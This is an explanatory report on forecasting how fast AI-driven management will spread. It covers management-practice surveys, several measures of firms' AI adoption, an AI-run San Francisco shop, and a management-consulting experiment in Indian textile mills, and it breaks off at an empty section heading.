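# Forecasting how fast AI-driven management will spread across the economy

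## What is AI-driven management, and what does it mean for it to spread?

AI-driven management is management in which artificial intelligence advises the people who run a firm, performs some of their tasks, or runs a unit of the firm with little human direction. Some firms produce far more than others with the same machines and workers, and economists attribute part of the difference to management practices, the routines by which a firm monitors work, sets targets, and rewards, promotes or removes people. Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues (2024), in *The International Empirics of Management*, found that manufacturers with more structured practices were on average more productive and more profitable in all 14 countries they compared. Yet many firms go decades without such practices, and the reasons are a good starting point for forecasting how quickly firms will let AI manage.

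AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming research or the economy. Forecasts of takeoff depend partly on how fast AI-driven management is expected to spread, because a capable system raises output only in firms that use it. Managers decide where to use it, so slow managers could hold takeoff back, and AI that does some of their managing could speed it up.

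### Management practices and how economists score them

The practices are mundane. *Management delivers*, a brief from the International Growth Centre, takes its examples from Indian textile mills: servicing machines regularly, recording quality defects systematically, and keeping track of old stock and getting rid of it. A badly run mill may do all of this now and then, but Scur and colleagues call a practice "structured" only if it happens the same way as a matter of course, without the plant manager having to see to it personally.

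A management score is a survey rating of how many structured practices a firm uses and how well it uses them. The most careful version comes from the World Management Survey, a telephone interview that economists have run in some 35 countries. A trained interviewer talks to a plant manager for about 45 minutes, asking open questions such as "Can you tell me how you monitor your production process?" and pressing for examples. *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2016) describes two precautions: the manager isn't told in advance that the answers will be scored, and the interviewer knows only the firm's name, industry and telephone number. On some calls, a second interviewer listens silently and scores the same answers, according to *WMS Methodology*.

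A factory interview covers 18 topics, each rated from 1 to 5, and researchers usually average the ratings. On monitoring, a factory that tracks a few measures haphazardly gets a 1, and one that tracks performance continuously and shows the results to all staff gets a 5. An interview costs $300 to $500, according to *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021), so statistical offices use a cheaper method.

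The United States uses a multiple-choice form, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which costs about $35 a response. The Census Bureau's *Methodological Documentation for the 2010 Management and Organizational Practices Survey* explains that each answer scores between 0 and 1, with 1 for the most structured practice, and that a plant's score is the unweighted average over 16 questions. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) sends a similar form to firms with at least ten workers in most industries.

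Both forms include a question about what the business did when a problem arose in production. On the British scale, a bakery whose oven keeps failing scores 0 if it does nothing, one third if it only repairs the oven each time, two thirds if it also replaces the faulty part so that the failure does not recur, and 1 if it also has a routine for finding worn parts before they break. On the American form, moving from one third to 1 on this question alone would raise a plant's overall score by about 0.04. For comparison, the average British firm scored 0.55 overall in 2023, according to the ONS. *Public Sector Management Practices Survey Pilot, 2023* (Daniel, Dey-Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.56 for public bodies, which were asked much the same questions.

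These numbers are rough. When two managers at the same American plant filled in the form separately, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.5, and Bloom and colleagues conclude from this that around half of the score is measurement error. Both kinds of survey also leave out pricing, marketing, finance and innovation, where experts agree less on what good practice is. Scur and colleagues acknowledge that the forms measure whether a routine exists better than how well people carry it out. This could become a bigger problem as AI spreads, because plants get top marks for tracking their performance indicators hourly or more often, and a plant could do that by installing software whose output nobody reads.

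### Three levels of AI-driven management

One way to tell the levels apart is by what happens if the human manager does nothing. If AI only advises, no management gets done. If AI performs management tasks, those tasks get done but the rest of the manager's work does not. If AI runs the unit, the business keeps operating.

A gift shop might have a manager and two assistants, one of whom keeps arriving late. At the advice level, the manager describes the problem to a chatbot, which drafts a lateness policy and a warning letter. The manager then decides whether to send the letter.

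At the task level, the shop has software that records arrival times, writes next week's rota, sets a sales target for each shift and sends a warning after the third late start. The manager still chooses the stock and hires and dismisses staff. This use of software is usually called algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as using software to automate, fully or partly, tasks that human managers traditionally did. It lists 15 such tasks, including allocating work schedules, tracking workers' location and sanctioning poor performance. Some of this software only collects data and contains no AI, so figures on algorithmic management overstate how far AI has spread at the task level.

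Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a real example of AI-driven management at the unit level. Andon Labs, which sets up AI-run businesses as experiments, operates it under an AI agent called Luna. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. At the company's café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by telephone and made the offers. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in the AI manager's voice, lists pricing, stock orders and staff schedules among dozens of daily decisions, most of them made without human input. The AI refers broken tools and strategic doubts to a human "Board". The post is the operator's own publicity, which is a reason for some caution.

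In August 2026, Andon Market dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna, the shop's AI manager, had written the rule on lateness but lost track of it. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* presents the dismissal as Luna's decision. However, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer.

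If Pandey is right, the shop operated at the unit level when it ordered stock and much closer to the advice level when it fired someone. A business can be at different levels for different decisions, so anyone counting "AI-run firms" will have to specify which decisions they are considering.

### Adoption, depth, and shares of what

Adoption is a firm's first regular use of a technology or practice. Depth of use is how much of the firm's work the technology touches. Adoption rates can understate differences in depth, as the OECD found when it surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 40% in Japan. But more than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools in the survey, while most Japanese adopters had only one type. The number of tools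 is itself a crude measure of depth, because a program that sets every shift in a building counts the same as one that sets a few.

A second confusion is between shares of firms and shares of employment. In the population that the ONS surveyed for 2016, 80% of firms had 10 to 49 workers, 16% had 50 to 249, and 4% had 250 or more. Suppose, for illustration, that these groups average 20, 100 and 1,000 workers. If all the large firms and no others adopt AI-driven management, adoption is 4% of firms and about 56% of jobs. If all the small firms and no others adopt it, adoption is 80% of firms and about 22% of jobs. Neither share measures the depth of adoption. If AI manages a tenth of the work in those large firms, it manages less than 6% of the work in the economy. So 4%, 56% and 6% could all be correct answers to the question of how far AI-driven management has spread. The share of work matters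 most for takeoff and is the hardest to measure.

### The S-shaped path

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice across and within firms over time. It usually follows an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow at first, while the technology is expensive and few people have seen it work. It speeds up as prices fall and firms copy their neighbours and rivals. Then it slows, because the remaining firms have the least to gain or face the most obstacles, and it levels off at a point that may be well below 100% of firms.

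This shape makes forecasting difficult because, early on, a technology that will reach 20% of firms can look much like one that will reach 90%. Forecasting is also harder because each level of AI-driven management has its own curve, as does depth of use inside adopting firms. The use of AI for advice could be near its ceiling while AI-run units have barely begun to spread.

Management may not belong on such a curve at all. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) sets out two possibilities. Some practices may work like a technology, raising productivity more or less wherever firms use them. Or they may be styles that suit only some circumstances, in which case a firm without them may have good reason, and nobody should expect them to spread everywhere. The similar pattern across 14 countries favours the technology view for basic routines, although the correlation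 could also arise simply because successful firms have more money to spend on management. The question is less settled for other kinds of work. Scur, Sadun and colleagues allow that a firm designing highly innovative products might do worse with strict targets at every step.

### Four questions a firm has to answer

The adoption curve is the sum of many separate decisions. MIT economist Mert Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, breaks each firm's decision into four questions: whether the firm knows about the technology, whether the technology is worth adopting, whether to adopt now or wait, and whether the firm will actually go through with it, given the attitudes of the people involved.

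The gift shop's owner has to know that software exists that could write the rota for a shop this small, and having heard of AI isn't enough. Demirer separates the costs of adoption into regulation, physical infrastructure and organisation. Organisational costs are probably the largest here, because the software needs clean sales records, new habits and some training. Economists call this complementary investment, the spending a technology needs before it pays. The benefits depend on scale, competitive pressure and how many others use the same technology. A chain of 500 shops, for example, can spread the set-up cost across all of them.

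Rapid progress in AI can delay adoption even among firms that intend to adopt, because they may save money by waiting for prices to fall. Suppose a system costs $6,000 to set up and saves $4,000 a year, so that it pays for itself in eighteen months. If the owner expects the set-up cost to fall to $1,000 by next year, waiting a year means losing $4,000 in savings but spending $5,000 less on set-up, which leaves the owner $1,000 better off.

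In the OECD survey, firms without algorithmic management tools most often cited cost as their reason for not using them. Staff resistance was the second most common reason in every country except the United States.

Only some of these obstacles are frictions, meaning things that delay a firm from adopting a tool that would be profitable for it. For example, the owner may never have heard of the tool. If a shop is too small for the tool to be profitable, its size is an obstacle but not a friction, and better information would not change that.

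### Orders from the top and tools from below

In his four questions, Demirer treats the firm as one decision-maker. Firms often aren't, so he also distinguishes top-down adoption, which management orders, from bottom-up adoption, which workers start. In top-down adoption, executives set a strategy and a budget, buy or approve the technology, connect it to the firm's data and security systems, and give staff access. Workers then take it up unevenly, and the firm measures the results and expands or drops the project. In bottom-up adoption, a worker finds a tool, tries it on her own tasks, finds it useful, and tells her colleagues. Eventually a manager notices, weighs the value against the risk, and either makes the tool official or restricts it.

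Managers mostly made the decision to adopt steam engines, electricity and mainframe computers, because these needed capital and buildings, but employees often brought in personal computers themselves. Demirer cites a 1983 magazine report of employees smuggling them into offices and claiming them on expenses as "paperweights and office supplies". He sees the same pattern in "shadow AI", the use of chatbots at work without formal approval, and cites a figure that 78% of AI users bring their own tools.

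The two routes do not suit all three levels of AI-driven management equally. A shop manager can take advice from a chatbot on her own phone without asking anyone, but she needs the owner's agreement to give an AI system access to the payroll or the authority to sign for stock. Advice will therefore probably spread somewhat as the personal computer did, and AI-run units more as the mainframe did. That would make the rapid uptake of chatbots a poor guide to how fast the other levels will spread.

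Employers seem to influence even whether workers use chatbots. *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (Sadun, 2025) highlights survey results in which 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of workers in six European countries. Differences in demographics, occupation, industry and firm size account for 55% of that gap. Employers' encouragement accounts for 80% of the rest, or about 4 of the 11 percentage points. The direction of influence is unclear, since employers may well encourage what their staff have already started doing.

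## How many firms use AI now, and how deeply?

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ by a factor of almost three. Census Bureau readings in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that 25.0% of American employers used it in the two weeks to November 1, 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives 55.9% for September among American customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports 69%, from a survey of executives in four countries. All three figures can be right because they cover different firms and define AI use differently.

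| Source | Firms covered | What counts as use | Latest figure | Likely error for firms in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | US employers of all sizes outside farming | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% (to November 1, 2026) | Too low |
| Ramp index | More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9% (September 2026) | Too high |
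| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Current use of at least one technology on a list | 69% (November 2025 to January 2026) | Too high |

### The Census series

The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau splits a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and sends questions to one group every two weeks, so each business gets them once every 12 weeks. No other source here tracks American firms as broadly or as often, so this survey is the closest thing to an adoption curve for AI, although the Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice.

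From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at the start and about 10% by late 2025. Read strictly, the question excluded uses such as a shop manager drafting a warning letter with a chatbot. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%.

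Most of that jump came from the new wording, so a single curve drawn through it would be misleading. Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The share of manufacturers reporting use went from about 5% to about 12%, presumably because much of their AI was in the office and not on the production line. The broader question is better for studying management, but there is only a year of data from it.

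Adoption sped up over that year. The share rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to April 19, 2026, and by another 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks, reaching 24.6% on October 4. Single readings are noisy, though. In early 2026, the share fell by 1.4 points between one survey and the next, then recovered.

The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. According to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The Bureau also replaced technical examples, such as natural language processing, with practical ones, such as forecasting, pricing and customer service. The odd name might put some respondents off, while the practical examples might remind others of AI they use. Any net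 effect was small, since the first two readings on the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%. The Bureau released survey data on November 19, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026), and 25.0% was the latest reading in Kent Applied's table four days later.

These percentages count every firm once, and Allen notes that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Large firms therefore barely affect the total, although they use AI more. Willison's averages over the six surveys to October 4 are:

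| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, size makes hardly any difference to AI use. The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to 19 workers, perhaps because a sole owner with two assistants can start using a chatbot without asking anyone.

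The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. If that ratio has held, the 25% of firms that now use AI employ about 44% of workers.

The Census figure is probably too low even as a count of firms. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, so at least one firm in 20 had staff using AI without counting itself as a user. Allen adds that 10% to 11% of respondents did not know whether their firm used AI, and that respondents may have learned from the survey's older, narrower wording to report only substantial use. Non-response is a bigger source of uncertainty, because only around 10% of businesses answered during the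 working paper's survey period. Firms that answer may differ from firms that don't, and it is hard to say whether this makes the figure too high or too low.

Most firms that don't use AI say it does not apply to their operations, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Some are surely right, so friction explains only part of their non-use.

### Payments and executives' answers

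Ramp's index records purchases, so unlike a survey, it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. It counts a business as an adopter in any month the business pays for an AI product. This misses free chatbots, AI features inside other software, and anything the business buys outside Ramp, but it includes subscriptions that nobody uses.

The more serious problem is that Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says the index shows that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but the index covers only Ramp's customers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ramp's sample leans towards smaller companies, so very large firms don't explain the high figure. A more likely explanation is that firms that choose a financial technology company to handle their spending are also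 quicker to buy other new software.

The index is more reliable for showing which industries are ahead. Information and finance lead in Ramp's data, while construction, accommodation and food services trail. The Census Bureau also finds high use in information and finance. St. Louis Fed economists found that industry predicts adoption much better than firm size does, although adoption is now spreading fastest among Ramp's medium-sized and large customers.

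*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov and colleagues, draws on business panels run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the German Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Staff verify the identities of the American respondents, and most respondents across the panels are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Respondents ticked the technologies their firm was using from a list that included text generation, image creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A firm counted as an adopter if it used at least one. The most common was text generation with large language models, which 41% of firms used.

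The share of firms using at least one AI technology was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Only Britain has an earlier figure, and its share had risen from 61% in less than a year.

The American result of 78%, which is weighted by employment, is 60 points above the Census figure for the same winter. In the working paper, Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers the same way and got 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points. This casts doubt on Allen's view that the largest part of the gap comes from which firms each survey covers and how it weights them.

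Most of the remaining gap between the surveys probably comes from differences in what they ask. Their results are closer when the questions are more alike. In the survey of executives, 54% of American workers were at firms using large language models, while in the Census survey, 41% were at firms whose workers used AI for their tasks.

Who answers the survey could also affect the result. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their firms use AI, though they may also know more about that use than whoever fills in the Census form. The 69% figure is best read as close to a ceiling for that winter, counting every firm in which anyone used any kind of AI for any purpose.

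In the same survey, however, most executives reported using AI little and seeing little effect from it. In a typical week, 28% did not use it themselves, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for more than five hours. The average was about 1.5 hours. More than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity. The average reported productivity gain across all firms was 0.29% over the three years.

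Executives could easily miss small effects. If AI saves each worker ten minutes a week, sales per employee will not change noticeably. But the Census Bureau's much larger survey gave a similar result for jobs. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms saw no effect on total employment in the previous six months, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Both surveys date from the winter of 2025–26, and most of the three years the executives were asked to judge came before the best current models existed, so the surveys are weak evidence about how AI is affecting firms in December 2026.

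### How deep the use goes

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of 15 business functions. Their data come from Census Bureau questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of firms using AI), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common. Among firms where workers used generative AI, 85% said workers used it for writing or editing, and about half said for searching for information.

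In Tabarrok's summary of the same data, 64% of the firms that had adopted AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Another 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired someone with AI skills. Most adopters had not begun to make the complementary investments that AI may need before it has an effect, which may be one reason why so few reported any.

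These counts of functions don't distinguish a firm that uses AI in marketing once a fortnight from one that uses it all day. The best evidence on intensity comes from OpenAI's own records. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that organisations buy and administer centrally. They measured use in output tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. Total output rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, it rose roughly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers, which an adoption rate would not capture.

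Token counts have their own weakness, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens without necessarily doing more useful work. The data also cover only one product, and all five researchers either work at OpenAI or were its paid contractors. Still, longer answers alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in nine months. Part of the rise came in early 2026, when growth accelerated among old and new customers at the same time, which suggests that the product or the models had improved.

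Among listed American companies, larger firms were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. If this holds for AI in general, employment-weighted adoption rates overstate how much of the economy's work involves AI.

Yu and colleagues instead looked for deep use in the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, the main American index of large listed firms. American law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, which should discourage hype. The team extracted the paragraphs that mentioned AI and had a language model score each company from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means AI is part of specific products or processes, 4 means the company uses it at production scale and expects financial results, and 5 means AI is central to strategy and embedded across the business.

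In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Another 18% showed no sign of using AI, and the remaining 61% or so were either exploring it or using it in particular places. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies. No banks scored 5 and 85% scored 3, although banks usually rank high in adoption surveys.

The method probably understates routine internal use, because a company has little reason to tell investors that its managers draft memos with a chatbot. It also mixes AI that a company sells with AI that it uses to run itself. Meta's 5, for example, rests largely on systems that rank posts and help advertisers, which a company could have without any change in how its managers work.

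### How much of this is management?

None of these series measures AI-driven management directly, and research on firms' AI use rarely measures anything close to it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that only four recorded what the firms used it to achieve.

The Census category closest to advice is strategy and business development. If 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and 45% of those used it for that function, about 8% of all firms did so. The category is a loose fit, since it could include market research or a sales pitch. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) also lists human resources and finance, which would involve some management, but neither was among the three most common uses.

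The executive survey suggests that AI advice is more widespread than this, though lightly used. About seven in ten executives used AI in a typical week, but 1.5 hours is only about 3% of a 45-hour week, and some of that time must have gone on emails rather than decisions.

ChatGPT records show that in the average organisation, six months after it bought ChatGPT Enterprise, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users and executives about 10%. Both groups sent fewer messages than their colleagues, while early-career staff sent eight or nine more a week than the average user in the same organisation. Chatterji and colleagues did not have staff numbers by rank, so their data cannot show whether managers were more or less likely than others to use the tool.

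Their task categories don't separate out management either. Executives leaned more than others towards topic overviews, facts and figures, legal questions and finance, which looks like gathering information before a decision. But a manager's request for help with a lateness policy would probably be counted under writing, along with everyone else's writing requests.

The evidence about tasks is worse. In the Census supplement, about 10% of firms using AI said AI had performed a task that an employee used to do. That is roughly 2% of all firms, and most of those tasks were probably not managerial.

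The OECD's figure for algorithmic management, 90% of American firms, is far higher than the Census Bureau's figure partly because it includes software without AI. For example, the OECD would count a program that has scheduled shifts since 2018, but the Census Bureau probably wouldn't. The share of firms in which AI, rather than older software, performs management tasks could be 1% or 30%, and nothing published so far rules out either.

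There is no data series on AI-run units. The closest proxy is the use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps with limited supervision. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as scaling. About two in ten organisations were scaling agents that write software, so a good part of the total is probably coding, which is employees' work rather than management. The evidence on businesses in which AI sets the prices, orders the stock and draws up the rota still consists of individual cases such as Andon Market.

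## How slowly do good management practices spread?

The average American manufacturer scores 3.33 on the World Management Survey's scale from 1 to 5. Indian manufacturers of similar size average 2.69, and those in Brazil and China 2.67 (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011, *Does Management Matter?*). Gaps within a country can be larger. Scores among 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai ranged from 1.89 to 3.28, so the best nearly matched the average American firm. That range is about twice the gap between the Indian and American averages.

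These gaps go along with large differences in productivity. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Bloom and colleagues estimate in *Management as a Technology?* that management accounts for about 30% of productivity gaps, both between countries and between firms in the same country. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2014) gave a preliminary estimate of about a quarter in *The New Empirical Economics of Management*. If management explains 30% of a twofold gap, measured in logarithms, better management alone would make the 90th-percentile plant about 23% more productive than the 10th-percentile one.

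The 30% figure comes from a model that treats management as a stock, like machinery, which wears out unless the firm keeps adding to it:

management this year = (1 − decay rate) × management last year + new investment

The team fitted this model to repeated surveys of the same firms and found that management wears out faster than machinery and costs more to change. Both would help explain why good practices spread slowly. But the model relies on survey data, which cannot separate cause from effect. An experiment can, and the best-known one took place in those 17 weaving firms.

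### The Indian experiment

In 2008, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues hired a large international consultancy to give free advice to weaving firms with 100 to 1,000 employees. The consultants telephoned 66 firms. Of these, 34 were interested and 17 agreed to take part, so about three-quarters turned down free help. The firms that refused mostly said they didn't need it, or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week. Some may also have wanted to keep outsiders from finding tax irregularities.

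The 17 firms had about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales on average, which put them in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers by size. All were family-owned, and they had typically been in business for 20 years. The firms had 28 plants between them, but the team could afford to collect detailed performance data from only 20. It picked 14 of these at random for the full programme (the treated plants) and used the other six for comparison (the control plants). The remaining eight plants got no consulting, but the consultants kept a record of their practices.

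The consultants listed 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, covering maintenance, quality, stock, staff and orders. They recorded whether each plant used each practice. Before the experiment, 93% of the treated plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% checked the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

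All 20 plants received a one-month diagnosis that ended with a list of recommendations. The control plants then got only occasional light advice. For the next four months, a consultant spent about 15 days a month in each treated plant, setting up the procedures with its managers. When a plant introduced daily production meetings, for example, the consultant sat in for the first few weeks and helped the managers run them. Over the whole project, treated plants received an average of 733 hours of consulting, compared with 225 for control plants.

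By August 2010, the treated plants had gone from using 26% of the practices to using 63%, a gain of 38 percentage points. The control plants gained 12 points. More than 100 other plants around Mumbai had no part in the project, and on average their practices did not change between 2008 and 2011 (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). This is probably the best indication of how fast the practices were spreading unaided, although three years is a short time to observe a slow process.

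The new practices quickly improved the plants' performance. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary of the published results, reports that defects fell by roughly half and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity, meaning output relative to all inputs, rose by about 17% within a year. The researchers estimated the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant per year, which would have roughly doubled a plant's earnings.

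The plants' earlier problems show how such dull routines could matter this much. A faulty loom used to spoil cloth for weeks because the workers who mended the cloth had no way to get the loom repaired. With daily defect figures, managers could deal with the fault at the next day's meeting. The plants had also been holding about four months' supply of yarn, including old stock that some firms didn't know they had.

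Better records also led owners to delegate more. With daily figures for stock and output, they had less reason to fear that a plant manager was stealing yarn. An owner whose plant made the average improvement would typically go from visiting every day to visiting three times a week. Computer use also rose by about six hours a week, from an average of 14, because someone had to process the new data.

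With only 17 firms, a few unusual ones could distort the results. To check, the researchers reshuffled the labels "treated" and "control" among the firms many times and counted how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one. In the 2011 version of the study, this happened about 2% of the time for defects, 10% for output and 14% for yarn stocks. The evidence on defects is therefore strong, but the 17% productivity figure, which combines all three, could be fairly inaccurate. The profit figure is even less certain, because owners would not show their accounts and the team had to calculate profits from the changes in defects, stock and output.

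The consultants also collected the data on their own success, although a researcher visited roughly every other month to check it. All the firms were volunteers from one industry in one part of India. Their management scores were almost identical to those of the firms that refused to take part, but the volunteers may still have been more willing to change.

### Why the owners had not done it already

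If the practices were this profitable, it is odd that firms had gone 20 years without them. Every two months, the consultants recorded a reason for each missing practice in each plant, working through a fixed series of questions. They asked whether anything outside the firm prevented the practice, whether the plant knew about it, whether its present staff and equipment could manage it, and whether the owner thought it would pay. The answers for the treated plants, as a percentage of all practices, were:

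| Reason for not using a practice | One month before help began | Nine months after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the plant knew of it | 18.5% | 0% |
| The owner thought it would not pay, and the consultants disagreed | 44.4% | 30.2% |
| The owner lacked time or ability, or kept putting it off | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| The consultants agreed that it would not pay | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Other | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All practices not in use | About 74% | About 38% |

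Owners' ignorance of the practices was easy to fix and had almost disappeared after five months. Disbelief that the practices would raise profits was more than twice as common at the start and fell by only about a third. According to J-PAL, owners had often never heard of the rarer practices, such as daily factory meetings or rules for how much stock to hold. They knew about common ones, such as recording defects and machine stoppages, but didn't think these would raise profits.

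Many owners said, often correctly, that their cloth was as good as that of other local firms, but local quality was poor by international standards. Most had heard of preventive maintenance but preferred to run each machine until it broke. The consultants rarely won such arguments by explanation alone. They usually persuaded the managers to try maintenance on a few machines, then extended it to the rest of the plant once it had worked.

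Of the plants in the experiment, the control plants were the most like firms that get good advice and little else. They received a month of expert attention and a tailored list of recommendations, yet nine months later the share of practices met with disbelief had fallen only from 46.7% to 42.2%. This suggests that AI business advice may not spread good management just by being cheap and well informed.

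Money was not much of an obstacle, since the practices cost less than $3,000 per firm to put in place. The firms invested an average of $880,000 each over the two years of the project, much of it in machines and new factories. Time was scarcer, as the owners already worked 68 hours a week on average. Some took months to introduce a practice after accepting that it was worthwhile.

The largest category may be overstated, though, because the consultants decided when an owner was wrong. They sided with the owners on only 0.5% of practices, and people who recommend practices for a living may be too quick to call a sceptic misinformed. The practices that firms later chose to keep are a useful check on the consultants' judgment.

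### What was left in 2017

In January 2017, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned with the same consultancy, and all 17 firms agreed to take part again. The treated plants had used 25% of the practices at the start and 60% in 2011, when the team last measured them. By 2017 they used 46%. The control plants had gone from 28% to 40%, then fallen to 32%.

The result was better than the four researchers and three consultants involved had predicted before the visit. On average, they expected the treated plants to be at 40%. At a leading consultancy where two of the researchers had once worked, people generally believed that such improvements last about three years. But every treated plant improved between 2008 and 2011 and then slipped back, with no sign of the self-sustaining improvement that admirers of Toyota's methods describe.

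Plants dropped some practices and kept others. Seven plants had started displaying written procedures for preparing and weaving the yarn, and all seven stopped. Ten of the 11 that had put up standard procedures for quality supervisors took them down. All 20 plants that had begun recording defects by type kept doing so. Preventive maintenance spread from 40% of the plants in treated firms in 2008 to 70% in 2011 and 95% in 2017. The owners were therefore wrong to be sceptical of maintenance early on, though they may well have been right about the wall displays.

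The treated plants had abandoned 16.7% of all practices since 2011. Directors and plant managers attributed 9.9 percentage points of this, more than half, to a change of plant manager. They attributed another 3.9 points to directors having less time for the plant, often because they were needed at another family business, and 2.9 to a judgement that the practice wasn't worth it. A routine built into software might survive a change of manager better, although the new manager could still ignore its reports.

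The long-run effect on performance is harder to judge. The team had only two months of consultants' time and could not collect output data, so it counted looms and workers instead. Treated firms had increased their looms per worker by 51% since 2008, relative to the control firms. The researchers inferred a 35% rise in labour productivity from the usual relationship between looms per worker and output per worker in the local industry. The increase in looms per worker is unlikely to be chance, but the inferred 35% deserves less weight than the productivity figure from the first year.

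### Copying inside firms and between them

The practices spread well inside the treated firms. Five plants that belonged to these firms but received no consulting had increased their use of the practices by 17.5 percentage points by August 2010, more than the control plants gained from a month of diagnosis. The owners had seen what worked in one plant and copied it to the others. By 2017, the firms' plants that had received no consulting were using 47% of the practices, slightly more than the plants that had received it.

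Hardly any practices spread from one firm to another. Between 2011 and 2017, the average plant adopted 1.1% of the 38 listed practices by copying other firms, or about 0.4 of a practice. At that rate, a plant would copy one practice roughly every 14 years. The control firms copied somewhat faster, at about one practice every seven years, but the team found none that said it had learned from a treated firm.

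These rates are based on a few events and managers' memories, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They are still far too low to produce the fast middle stretch of an S-shaped curve. Adoption was probably slow partly because the benefits were hard to see from outside. Mills could not inspect their rivals' defect records, and weak competition let them stay in business without learning about those benefits.

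The contrast suggests that firm size matters a good deal for forecasting. The owner of a large chain can order every branch to adopt a practice that one branch already uses, while the same number of independent shops would each have to discover it. If AI-driven management spreads in a similar way, the share of workers at firms that use it could rise well ahead of the share of firms that use it.

### What a 6% yearly loss adds up to

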